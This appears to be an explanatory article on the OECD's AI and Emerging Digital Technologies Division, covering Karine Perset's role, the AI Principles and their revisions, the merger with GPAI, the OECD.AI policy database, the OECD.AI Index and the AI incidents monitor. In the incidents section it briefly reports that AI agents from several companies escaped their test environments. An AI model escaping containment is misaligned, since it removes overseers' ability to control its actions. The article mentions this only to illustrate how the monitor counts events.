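# The OECD's AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division since 2019, and Karine Perset's part in it

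## The team, its leaders and its place in the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), founded in 1961 and based in Paris, is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 member countries. Governments use it to compare policies, pool statistics and agree on common standards in fields from education to tax evasion. One of those standards, from May 2019, concerns artificial intelligence. A small team of permanent OECD staff helps governments put it into practice. In 2024 the team became a separate division, the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Division. Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed it since January 2026. Karine Perset, who led the AI work when the team was a small group inside a larger division, is now deputy head.

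### Who decides and who drafts

Member governments take the decisions at the OECD. Their delegates sit in the Council and in specialised committees below it, including the Digital Policy Committee, which oversees the digital work. The permanent staff, called the Secretariat, does the research, writes the drafts and organises the meetings. Its officials may propose the text of a standard, but only the Council can adopt one. Delegates must also "declassify" a committee's report, or formally agree to its publication, before it can be released. *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2024 (Volume 2)* (Holt, Lesher and colleagues, 2024) went through the usual steps. The Secretariat prepared the volume, delegates commented on it, and the Digital Policy Committee declassified its contents on 4 April and 6 September 2024.

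Officials speak and blog under their own names. The OECD's profiles of Karine Perset and Perset's colleagues carry a disclaimer that such opinions "do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD". The staff still have influence, because they write the first draft and choose much of the evidence. When the OECD set up a network of outside AI experts in 2020, the Secretariat also invited some of the members.

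The AI team belongs to the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation (STI), one of the large departments of the Secretariat. STI also covers consumer protection, industrial policy and science policy, so AI has always been one of many subjects there. Andrew Wyckoff directed STI from July 2009 to July 2023, and Jerry Sheehan succeeded him. Wyckoff's curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, lists 200 staff and an annual budget of 20 million euros for the directorate, which supported six committees and eleven working parties.

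### The AI Principles and the two bodies called AIGO

The OECD's work on AI began with a foresight forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. Between September 2018 and February 2019, a temporary group of experts worked out what a set of principles should cover. Its proposal became the basis of the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which the OECD Council adopted in May 2019 and which contains the OECD AI Principles. On its timeline, the OECD calls this the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

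There are ten principles, in two sets of five, and Perset (2022), in *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, lists them in short form. The first set describes the AI that governments want. It should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, and be robust, secure and safe, and the people and organisations behind it should be accountable for it. The second set is addressed to governments as makers of national policy:

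- support research and development in AI;
- provide data, computing power and other technology;
- create a suitable policy and regulatory environment;
- build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market;
- cooperate internationally, including on measurement.

A Recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment. The Council amended the text in May 2024. In the OECD's review of that year, *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*, the AI team wrote "we updated the OECD AI Principles". The team had worked on the revision, but the governments made the decision to amend the text.

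The abbreviation AIGO has stood for two different bodies in OECD documents on AI, and the OECD's timeline uses it for both. In documents from before March 2022, it means the expert group of 2018–19, which could only advise. It now means the Working Party on AI Governance, an official body that the OECD created in March 2022, made up of delegates who speak for their governments.

### From a project team to a division

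After the OECD adopted the Principles, STI's Digital Economy Policy Division built a website, the OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), to help governments see what others were doing. Audrey Plonk, who had come from the chipmaker Intel in 2019 to head the division, told VentureBeat in early 2020 that the OECD could have put the Principles "on the shelf" instead. At a meeting in Paris on 26–27 February 2020, Perset, Luis Aranda, Nobu Nishigata and Laura Galindo presented the new site to the outside experts, and Plonk and Perset explained the experts' role (OECD, 2020). Perset's title was administrator of the Observatory. Others may also have worked on the site behind the scenes.

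The title was still the same in June 2021, when Perset gave an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*. By April 2022 she headed an "AI Unit" in the Digital Economy Policy Division, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 women in AI who are helping bridge the gender equity gap* (2022). The unit therefore got its name in those ten months, around the time the OECD created the working party. It had little independence. The OECD's *Technical Analyst(s)*, a recruitment notice of July 2023, placed the new analysts under the "Senior Economist/Policy Analyst in charge of the AI policy work", who worked under the head of the whole division.

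That division was broad. Plonk led two committees and six working parties there, on digital and consumer policy, before becoming one of STI's two deputy directors in 2023. In 2024 the OECD split the division into three.

The month of the split is uncertain, and the best evidence for it is the credits in OECD publications. Two reports from May 2024 still reflect the old structure. *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2024 (Volume 1)* (Umana Dajud, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) credits the Digital Economy Policy Division, and *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (Caira and Russo, 2024) thanks Perset as head of that division's AI Unit. Russo and Oder also thank her in that role in a review of Germany published on 11 June. The second volume of the Outlook, published that autumn, credits two of the new divisions. The third new division appears on the title slide of *Co-existence of AI regulation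 and privacy regulation* (Gálvez Duran, 2024), a talk of 18 November. Authors write their acknowledgements some time before publication, so the change could have come slightly before June, and it was complete by mid-November.

Besides its work on AI, the new division runs the Global Forum on Technology, a series of meetings at which governments, companies and others discuss technologies, including quantum and immersive ones, before the policy problems become pressing. Some OECD biographies call it the Global Forum on Emerging Technologies. In April 2023, Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud was assigned to set up the forum, according to the OECD's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud* biography. She had previously run the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative hosted at the OECD, and she leads an Emerging Digital Technologies Unit.

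Perset became acting head. Her biographies give her that title, as do Russo, Oder and colleagues in the credits of an OECD report that staff of the European Union's AI Office commented on. The dates come only from the biographies, which describe her as acting head at a GPAI summit in December 2024 and still in the post in September 2025. Acting heads were not unusual after the reorganisation. For example, Molly Lesher was a unit head in the first volume of the Outlook and an acting head of division in the second.

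Applications for the permanent post closed on 10 December 2024, and the OECD promised to fill it "as soon as possible". Rendtorff-Smith started about thirteen months later, in January 2026, but it is unclear whether the appointment came from that competition or a later one. The OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith* biography gives the start date and lists earlier work as an adviser on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, research on AI policy at MIT, and years in humanitarian and peacekeeping work. Perset's current title of deputy head also comes from a biography, which doesn't date the change. Plonk's years as division head, 2019 to 2023, come from a biography too, though the meeting record of February 2020 confirms that Plonk held the post then.

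### Duties, staff and money

The fullest public description of the division is *Head of Division*, the OECD's job advertisement for its head. The head manages the working party, the Global Forum on Technology and the expert network, and must keep OECD.AI the "go to" resource on AI policy. The head also reviews drafts, represents the OECD abroad, builds consensus among delegates and drops low-priority work. The OECD asked for a "skilled negotiator" with at least ten years of senior experience, and offered a three-year contract with a salary starting at 12,109 euros a month. Only nationals of member countries could apply.

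According to the advertisement, the division has about 20 staff, including support staff. The OECD advertised the top posts of the two sister divisions with the same deadline, in *Head of Division* for data and privacy and *Head of Division, Digital Connectivity, Economics and Society*, so the three divisions can be compared at the same point in time.

| Division | Staff in late 2024 | Main bodies it serves |
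|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies | about 20 | Working Party on AI Governance, expert network, Global Forum on Technology |
| Data Flows, Governance and Privacy | about 20 | Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy, an expert community on data flows |
| Digital Connectivity, Economics and Society | about 30 | Digital Policy Committee, Committee on Consumer Policy, and a working party on communication networks |

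The AI division is roughly a tenth the size of STI as a whole, going by Wyckoff's figure of 200 for the directorate. The comparison is loose because that figure describes a period that ended in 2023. The table also shows that the connectivity division serves the parent committee, the Digital Policy Committee. The AI division serves a working party one level below it.

The figure of twenty dates from December 2024, and the division may have grown or shrunk under its new head. It also understates how many people write the reports. Three of the seven people who worked on the report by Russo and colleagues were consultants.

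The advertisement gives no budget, but it makes fundraising part of the job. The head must promote the division's work "so as to raise complementary grant/voluntary contribution funding", meaning money that governments or others give on top of the OECD's regular budget. The notices for the sister divisions have nearly the same clause. Germany has been a notable donor. Its federal government finances a research programme, begun in 2020, on AI and work, and its labour ministry helped pay for the OECD's review of German AI policy, which three German ministries had invited. South Korea supported a panel in 2021 on progress with the AI Principles, according to the OECD (2022).

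Arrangements like these let a team of 20 do more than its core budget would allow, but they also give donors some say over which subjects the team studies first. The German review is an awkward case because the government under review was also a funder, though that does not show that the money softened the findings.

### Perset's case for the OECD's role

Since 2020, Perset has argued in public, with little change, that governments should pool their evidence, build tools together and keep their rules compatible because AI crosses borders. In a 2020 interview with Emerj, *The Principles of AI Governance*, Perset compared AI with tax and the environment, where some problems need a global answer and others do not, and said that "those AI systems that have local impact will require local governance". In Perset's view, the G20's endorsement mattered because the size and spread of its economies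 made the Principles the beginning of a global benchmark.

The interview also includes a comparison with the early years of internet policy, when governments faced a technology that none of them could regulate alone. Perset had worked in that field as an adviser to the committee through which governments advise ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Perset had also learned how the OECD worked in an earlier post as counsellor to STI's director. Both jobs were in settings where governments have to be persuaded, and the case for the OECD also relies on persuasion.

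Perset was cautious about regulation in 2021, advising in the Rathenau Instituut interview to "move slowly" because strict early rules can also block inventions that make AI safer, such as methods for detecting bias. Perset preferred to experiment with policy by trying a rule on a small scale, evaluating it, and then expanding, changing or abandoning it. Perset also thought controls should rise with risk. A voluntary code might be enough for a low-risk system, while a high-risk one would need clear duties of disclosure and compliance. Asked for the best national policies, Perset mentioned a Canadian tool for assessing the impact of algorithms and Japanese guidelines on the use of AI, but declined to call anything best practice so early.

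Eighteen months later, Perset was more pressing. In her slides for a talk at the Lisbon Council in December 2022, she described compatible safeguards as "urgent" and the time to secure them as "now". But she warned against too much regulation as well as too little, and the urgent task was to make national rules fit together before each country had settled into its own. This is less of a reversal than it may seem, since one can want compatible rules and still want them to come slowly, although the two become harder to combine once large jurisdictions start to legislate.

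Werbach (2025), in the podcast interview *Karine Perset*, summarises the argument that the same algorithms now run in every sector and create shared risks, so countries that do not align their safeguards may repeat one another's mistakes. By September 2025 the OECD had more common tools to support this argument: a framework for reporting AI incidents and more than 250 indicators of countries' progress in investment, research, infrastructure and skills.

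This is a senior official's case for their own institution, and some parts are stronger than others. The argument from evidence is hard to dispute, since a small country drafting its first AI strategy gains from seeing sixty others. Compatible rules are harder to achieve. Shared data can help governments that already want to converge, but it gives no reason to do so to a government that sees looser rules as a commercial advantage, and the OECD has only a non-binding text to persuade it. The division between local and global systems is also less clear than the comparison with tax suggests, because one general-purpose model can serve both a village school and a multinational bank. Perset's answer in 2021 was to sort AI systems by their use and context, so that governments would at least share an understanding of the risk before they chose their rules.

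## How government delegates, experts and GPAI shape the work

Outside experts comment on the division's drafts before government delegates approve them. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has been part of this process since July 2024. It has its own governing bodies but shares the same Secretariat.

### The expert network

In July 2019 the Digital Policy Committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, agreed to create the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI). The expert group of 2018–19 had worked well, and the committee wanted similar advice on the rest of its AI programme. The committee has renewed the network's mandate every year since. The experts work in groups, each on one subject, such as AI incidents or the climate effects of computing. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. The experts receive no fee and normally pay for their own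 travel.

The OECD's terms of reference for the network probably date from 2024, since they use the committee's new name but still place the staff in the old division. Under these terms, delegates to the committee and its working party nominate most of the experts. Each OECD country may nominate two members per group, as may each of four bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The Secretariat passes the names to the group's co-chairs, who decide whom to invite. Appointments last a year, and the co-chairs consider attendance before renewing them. Some participants are "observers", but the only practical difference is that members get priority when meeting rooms are short of seats.

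The Secretariat has more influence than the nomination rules suggest. It proposes the co-chairs, normally at least two per group, and selects them after consulting member countries and experts. With the co-chairs' approval, it can invite more experts when a discipline, region or interest is missing. Reports should accurately reflect what the group decided. But co-chairs give three to five hours a month and other experts about two and a half, so the staff who draft the reports will usually know the text better than anyone else in the meeting.

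Co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning that nobody objects to a text in the group's last meetings or through its official channels. They may settle for rough consensus, in which a minority disagrees but a "broad majority" agrees. A broad majority is at least half the participants plus one. If a group doesn't reach rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, as long as it describes the disagreement neutrally.

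This low threshold matters less than it might, because a group's agreement is not binding. The expert groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot take official decisions or issue guidance in the OECD's name. Governments are responsible for OECD standards. Experts may work for companies with a stake in the outcome, and the rules ask them to set such interests aside. The rules also let experts withdraw from a discussion but do not require them to do so.

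### The working party

The Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) began as one of these groups. From February 2020 to March 2022, it was an expert group on national AI policies that compared how governments were carrying out the AI Principles, and it published a report on their progress in June 2021. The committee then turned the group into an official working party. Its delegates are mostly the officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries, and the European Commission and the four stakeholder bodies also take part.

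AIGO directs the committee's programme of work on AI, according to the OECD's summary of its mandate. Delegates compare national policies, supervise the data on OECD.AI, study emerging technologies and help countries outside the OECD apply its standards. They also connect the expert groups to the official programme.

Part of its work is checking the OECD's contributions to other organisations. When a United Nations advisory board on AI asked for comments by 31 March 2024, delegates considered the text at meetings on 29 February and 26 March, according to the OECD's submission (OECD, 2024).

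### Two revisions of the AI Principles

The Recommendation that contains the AI Principles also defines an "AI system", and governments can use that definition in their own laws. A review of the whole text was due by 2024, but member countries decided to revise the definition first. The Digital Policy Committee approved a draft in a joint session with AIGO on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. These dates come from the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

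Diplomacy was part of the reason for the hurry. The European Union and Japan were working on their own rules, and the OECD described the update in a blog post as a timely occasion to align the definitions. It also explained the changes in wording there.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can acquire goals that nobody programmed directly |
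| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which now include "content" | To stress the role of input and to cover generative AI |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Operates with "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems go on changing in use |

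The first change is the most substantive. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that a chatbot fell outside the definition because no human had defined its objectives. The OECD's example is ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. Adding "content" changed less, since the OECD regards text and images as a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision.

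"Infers" is harder to define. The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by running input through a model. Read loosely, that could include a spreadsheet with a simple statistical forecast. The one-sentence definition cannot settle such cases, and the OECD (2024) followed it with an explanatory memorandum in March 2024.

The wider revision took longer. In 2019 the Council had told the committee to report on the Recommendation within five years. AIGO prepared the report and found that the Principles were still relevant but some provisions needed updating. Ministers adopted the amendments on 3 May 2024.

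Generative AI prompted several of the changes. The principle on human rights now covers misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and calls for respect for freedom of expression. Safeguards should also address misuse, whether intentional or not. Under the safety principle, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Ministers also added environmental sustainability and, because so many countries had started writing AI rules, asked governments to make those rules work together.

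On transparency, the 2019 version states that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the result using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 version adds data sources but calls for this information only "where feasible and useful", and it lists the right to challenge separately.

The OECD's account of the two revisions mentions AIGO, the committee and the Council, but no expert group. Experts may well have commented, but government delegates were now doing preparatory work that the expert group of 2018–19 had done for the original Principles.

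### GPAI as a separate body

GPAI gave experts a larger role. France and Canada announced it in 2019, and it started in 2020 with fifteen founding members and a secretariat hosted at the OECD. The OECD (2024) later described its purpose as bridging the gap between theory and practice. Experts ran applied projects with help from centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo.

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), experts held six of the twelve seats on the Steering Committee, and the experts' chair co-chaired the committee. People could nominate themselves as experts. The working groups elected their own co-chairs and were solely responsible for their reports. Each report had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD". Governments had the final say on themes, projects and budgets, so the experts had more freedom over their conclusions than over their choice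 of topics.

The experts were dissatisfied with this. Their main recommendation in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 was a stronger relationship with member governments. They wanted those governments to adopt projects and help expand them. Joanna Shields, the outgoing chair, wrote that GPAI needed "to better empower our experts". The 2024 reform was much better suited to building closer ties with governments than to giving the experts more power.

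### How the merger came about

The OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a new one but failed, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024. A concept note by GPAI's secretariat (GPAI, 2024) describes what followed. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May. In March it proposed either keeping GPAI's structure but moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or creating a joint body with the OECD under GPAI's name. On 7 March the members' Executive Council chose the joint body.

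The note doesn't give the arguments for that choice. The timetable may have favoured it, since a new home for the secretariat would have needed staff, premises and money within four months. Members kept revising the text until 26 June, mainly to clarify the role of the three centres, the meaning of "equal footing" and control of the budget. Ministers then had two days to object in writing, and silence counted as approval.

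GPAI (2024) announced the "integrated partnership" in a declaration from New Delhi in early July. In the same text, the ministers recalled promising in December 2023 to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity".

### The new structure

The Plenary is the main working body. It includes all members, meets at least twice a year, and decides by consensus on the work programme, new members and publications. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's business, perhaps monthly, but takes no decisions. Ministers meet as the Council, which gives general direction and endorses results, and the host country pays for the meeting. The plan also merged ONE AI with GPAI's experts into one expert community, which now has more than 500 people.

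A report goes through these steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on it, and then the Plenary does.
3. The Secretariat writes the full report in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary gives further comments, or approves and declassifies the report.
5. The OECD publishes it with both logos.

This resembles the OECD's usual procedure, except that a wider group of governments takes part at the end. Databases go through a similar process, and the Plenary comments on them before they go live.

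The table compares the rules before and after the merger.

| | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' place in governance | Half the seats on a committee that could take decisions | Seats on a Steering Group that takes none, and observer status in the Plenary |
| Becoming an expert | Nomination by a member or by oneself | Nomination by a member, or an invitation from the Secretariat |
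| Government decisions | Usually a two-thirds majority if someone objected | Consensus |
| Responsibility for reports | The experts who wrote them | The Plenary, which must approve them |
| Annual fee | 54,000 euros per member | 20,000 euros for members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |

### What has happened since

The Plenary first met on 12–13 November 2024, and the Council met in Belgrade on 4 December. Perset reported on the Plenary and outlined projects for 2025. The Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed that GPAI was still the official name, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and listed subjects for GPAI's work, including employment, intellectual property, farming and biotechnology.

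The need for consensus affected that text. The chair left out a suggested reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI because members did not all agree, according to GPAI's summary record (2025), although ministers had reaffirmed the UNESCO Recommendation in New Delhi five months earlier. One delegation also needed more time for its internal approvals. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) records that the EU's member states finished theirs on 19 December, and the Government of Serbia's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* page dates the text's adoption to 26 December.

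Slovakia planned to host the next Council on 25–26 November 2025 and to have ministers adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). An AI forum did take place in Bratislava that week, but Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists its three main events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on education and an OECD forum on skills. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no declaration after Belgrade. Ministers may have met without adopting a text, or the GPAI meeting may not have gone ahead.

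The Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. GPAI's summary (2026) describes plans to track computing capacity and investment, study AI agents and write a policy toolkit with countries outside the partnership. Ministers also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. The partnership now has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted 29 before the merger.

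New members must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, be able to nominate qualified experts, and show that they take a proactive role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. Human rights organisations have long criticised Saudi Arabia's record, so its admission raises the question of how strictly members apply the last condition. Members decide by consensus, so no government blocked the admission.

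AIGO has continued alongside the Plenary, and their roles overlap. AIGO oversees the Digital Policy Committee's AI programme and prepares changes to OECD standards, as it did in 2023 and 2024, while the Plenary approves the work that carries GPAI's name. But all 38 OECD countries belong to both, the same Secretariat serves both, and both discuss national policy and emerging risks. The first Steering Group also included AIGO's whole bureau, the delegates who steer the working party. The merger has therefore given most governments a second forum for much the same subjects, though it also lets the eight members outside the OECD vote on work they could not otherwise approve.

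### How equal the members are

GPAI's concept note defines "equal footing" as no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation. This seems to hold inside the Plenary. Every member can block a decision, and three non-OECD countries (India, Serbia and Singapore) have chaired or co-chaired.

The promise is weaker where the partnership depends on the OECD. The partnership works under OECD rules of procedure, and its budget is part of the OECD budget, which countries outside the OECD do not adopt. Those countries also cannot vote in the OECD Council on the Recommendation that every partnership member must accept. The concept note also promised arrangements to let nationals of all members apply for Secretariat jobs supporting the partnership. Yet the post of division head, advertised later that year, was closed to nationals of members outside the OECD.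 This may not break the note's promise, because the post also covers other OECD work, but the division head manages the staff who serve the whole partnership.

The merger made membership cheaper and removed a second secretariat, as its supporters intended, but it also moved costs onto a budget that OECD countries control. Under the old rules, 29 equal shares of 54,000 euros would have brought in nearly 1.6 million euros. Under the new ones, the eight non-OECD countries would contribute 20,000 euros each, or 160,000 euros a year in total, slightly more than the starting salary of the division's head. The OECD's core budget for AI covers most of the rest.

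### Whether the experts lost independence

An expert group could once publish under GPAI's name on its own responsibility. Now a single government can, in principle, hold up a report in the Plenary, where the experts have no vote. The UNESCO reference shows how a disputed phrase can be dropped when a text needs consensus, although a ministerial declaration is more political than a research paper.

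The OECD replies that the merger builds "important bridges between AI policy development and research", and that one body costs less than two and duplicates less work. What the experts themselves wrote in 2022 gives this argument some support. Governments could easily ignore a report they weren't responsible for, and they are more likely to read one that their own delegates have approved. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how often delegates weaken a finding before they approve it, which readers can rarely tell from a published report.

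Working with the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, the experts can still run projects outside the official programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand with its own logo. Members have three weeks to comment on each proposal, but the concept note does not specify whether an objection would stop it. The partnership's budget does not pay for this work. France, Canada and Japan fund the centres directly, so an expert who wants to avoid the Plenary still needs the support of one of those governments or of another sponsor.

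## What the team publishes and how its data tools work

The division and its experts publish most of their work on OECD.AI, which the OECD launched on 27 February 2020. According to the OECD's account of the launch, Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry, said the site was needed because officials discussing a policy have to cite what other countries do. The site began with a database of national policies. The team has since added a monitor of harmful events, an index of countries' progress and papers on how AI may develop.

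### The policy database

The OECD built the database with the European Commission. OECD's *A platform to share and shape AI policies* explains that countries and other contributors enter and update the initiatives, and that visitors can compare them. The OECD says experts around the world help maintain the current version, called the Policy Navigator. It has also planned a simpler form to let national contact points add entries directly.

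Relying on contributors suits a team of about 20, which could not follow every ministry in the world. But the contributors decide what to list, how to describe it and whether to update the entry when a programme ends.

On 25 August 2022 the database held initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union. Seven more countries, including Nigeria, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, followed soon afterwards. By September 2026 it covered more than 90 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report by Karamanli (2026) for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The newer figure includes international organisations, so the two are not quite comparable.

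The 2022 count comes from Susan Aaronson's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Aaronson examined what governments were doing to promote trustworthy AI and whether they evaluated those efforts. Fewer than one per cent of the listed programmes had an evaluation.

The entries were uneven. Argentina had listed its national AI plan twice, and Australia had listed one scholarship programme under two titles. Some entries predated the AI boom, including an Italian supercomputing consortium from 1969 and a Belgian research programme from 1986. Aaronson found no connection to AI in a Portuguese scheme for simplifying paperwork. The OECD's categories were also unclear in places, so Aaronson re-sorted the initiatives by hand, while acknowledging that many fitted more than one type.

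Only 41 initiatives, or five per cent, had a word such as "trust", "responsible" or "ethical" in the title. The OECD filed 170 under its principles for trustworthy AI, which is still only about a fifth of the total. Aaronson's figure is a minimum, since a rule can protect people without such a word in its title. The OECD counted Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example.

The database is therefore useful for finding policies but unreliable for ranking governments by how many they have, since a long list may reflect an active government or just a diligent contact point. Colombia and Turkey were among the most active contributors in 2022, though neither was a leading producer of AI research.

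The OECD's June 2021 report on national implementation combined the database with information that governments gave the expert group on national policies. It followed policy from design through implementation and monitoring to international cooperation, and covered only the five principles addressed to governments. Because Canada had published the first national AI strategy only in 2017, plans were easier to compare than results. A chapter of the *OECD Digital Economy Outlook 2024 (Volume 1)* included a newer snapshot of implementation.

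### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD released the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026. It combines 28 indicators into a measure of how far a country has carried out the Recommendation, according to the technical paper (OECD, 2026). The indicators fall under the five policy areas for governments, and while some were already on OECD.AI, others are new (OECD, 2026).

To build a score, the statisticians first make the data comparable and estimate missing values. They then put every indicator on a common scale, weight the results and add them up. Suppose Country A publishes 29 AI research papers per 100,000 people, while the lowest figure in the OECD is 5 and the highest is 35. On a scale from 0 to 100, Country A could receive 80, because 29 is four-fifths of the way from 5 to 35. The statisticians would convert its other research indicators the same way and combine them all into a research score. The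 table continues the example with invented scores for two countries and two possible sets of weights.

| Policy area | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 80 | 50 |
| Data, computing and other technology | 60 | 55 |
| Policy and regulatory environment | 40 | 75 |
| Skills and jobs | 70 | 55 |
| International cooperation | 50 | 60 |
| Total with equal weights | 60 | 59 |
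| Total if the policy environment counts double | 57 | 62 |

Country A leads on the first total and trails on the second, although neither country has changed. Any composite index has this problem, which is one reason rival rankings of countries' AI readiness often disagree. НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, reports that the OECD tested how sensitive its results were. The first results, for 2023 and 2024, showed large differences between countries and between the parts of the index. A ministry will probably find the scores for separate areas more useful than the total, because they show where the country is behind.

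The finished index is narrower than the original plan. The OECD's web page for the project, *AI Index*, describes a measure that would be built on all ten principles and assess whether AI was trustworthy and good for people as well as innovative. The 2026 version is organised around the five principles for governments. A country could therefore score well on research, computing and skills while its companies or police used AI in ways that breached the other five principles. The index also came out too late to inform the 2024 review of the Principles, as the OECD had wanted it to.

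Those other principles are harder to measure. Countries publish figures on research spending, but few have comparable data on whether people can challenge an automated decision. The OECD can add indicators later, and it plans to extend the index from its own members to all GPAI members.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that promotes AI for public benefit, paid for part of the work and had a place in the expert group. Government delegates discussed drafts of the paper in the working party and the Digital Policy Committee, so governments had a say in how the OECD would measure them. That makes them more likely to accept the results, but it may also have made it harder to include the least flattering indicators.

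The AI Policy Toolkit, which the OECD introduced in a post of 3 June 2026, is meant to help a ministry that scores badly decide what to do next. Governments use it to map their policies, choose priorities and search for examples from other countries. The OECD tested the idea in interviews and in workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. A separate catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and 130 metrics is for people who build or use AI systems and want to check, for instance, whether a system is fair.

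### Counting incidents and hazards

The OECD bases its work on AI harm on two definitions it published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, if a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, the event is an incident if the patient falls ill and a hazard if a pharmacist notices the mistake in time.

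The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD launched in November 2023, searches the news for both. At launch it used Event Registry, a service that collects and groups news stories and then processed about 150,000 English-language articles a day. Software picks out stories about AI and groups those that describe the same event. AI models then classify the event as an incident or a hazard and label it by industry, type of harm, severity and the people affected. This method covers far more news than a small team could read, but the models' errors can enter the data.

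Many of the labels come from the OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems, which describes a system along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Australian road cameras that detect drivers using their phones, described in *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (Perset, Reimsbach-Kounatze and colleagues, 2022), illustrate these dimensions. The people affected are drivers, who cannot easily opt out and whose privacy is at stake. The economic context is road safety and law enforcement. The input is high-resolution images of people in their cars, and the model was trained on examples to recognise what a driver is doing. The task is recognition, and the output is a judgement that a driver is probably holding a phone. The framework doesn't produce a risk score, but a regulator can use it to decide what to check,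 such as whether a police officer reviews the image before anyone is fined.

In February 2025 the OECD added a common framework for reporting incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and draws on the classification framework, the monitor, an independent incident database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. Regulators that describe their cases in the same way can combine them and notice when a product failing in one country has already failed in another. Reporting is voluntary, so the framework's value depends on how many governments build it into their own rules.

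Media reports of incidents and hazards rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, gave these figures at the AI summit in India, as transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026).

Wider use of AI and more press coverage both raise the total, so its three-and-a-half-fold increase doesn't show that AI became that much more dangerous. The share of firms in OECD countries that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Journalists also became far more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so an error that nobody would have reported in 2021 could make headlines in 2025. The total also combines events that hurt someone with events that only might have.

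Other harms never reach the press. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system may not know that AI was involved, and a company that discovers a fault may keep quiet. The monitor will tend to miss such harms, as well as local stories in languages it covers poorly. It is more likely to pick up events that are visible, dramatic or connected with a famous company.

It is also not always obvious what to count as one event. A December 2026 post on OECD.AI mentions recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments, and links to a single entry in the monitor. Someone investigating the causes would want to treat the four companies' cases separately.

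The monitor can still alert a regulator to a new type of harm within days, and it provides examples to study in detail. Changes in the mix of cases, such as a growing share involving fraud, are probably more informative than the total, though trends in reporting affect them too. To estimate how often AI causes harm, governments would need reports from the companies and public bodies that use it, and figures on how much they use it.

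### What the AI Futures group ranked

In 2023 the AI unit and the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, a separate part of the Secretariat, set up an Expert Group on AI Futures to consider how AI might develop. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a foresight official in Germany's labour ministry. Perset opened the first meeting on 13 July.

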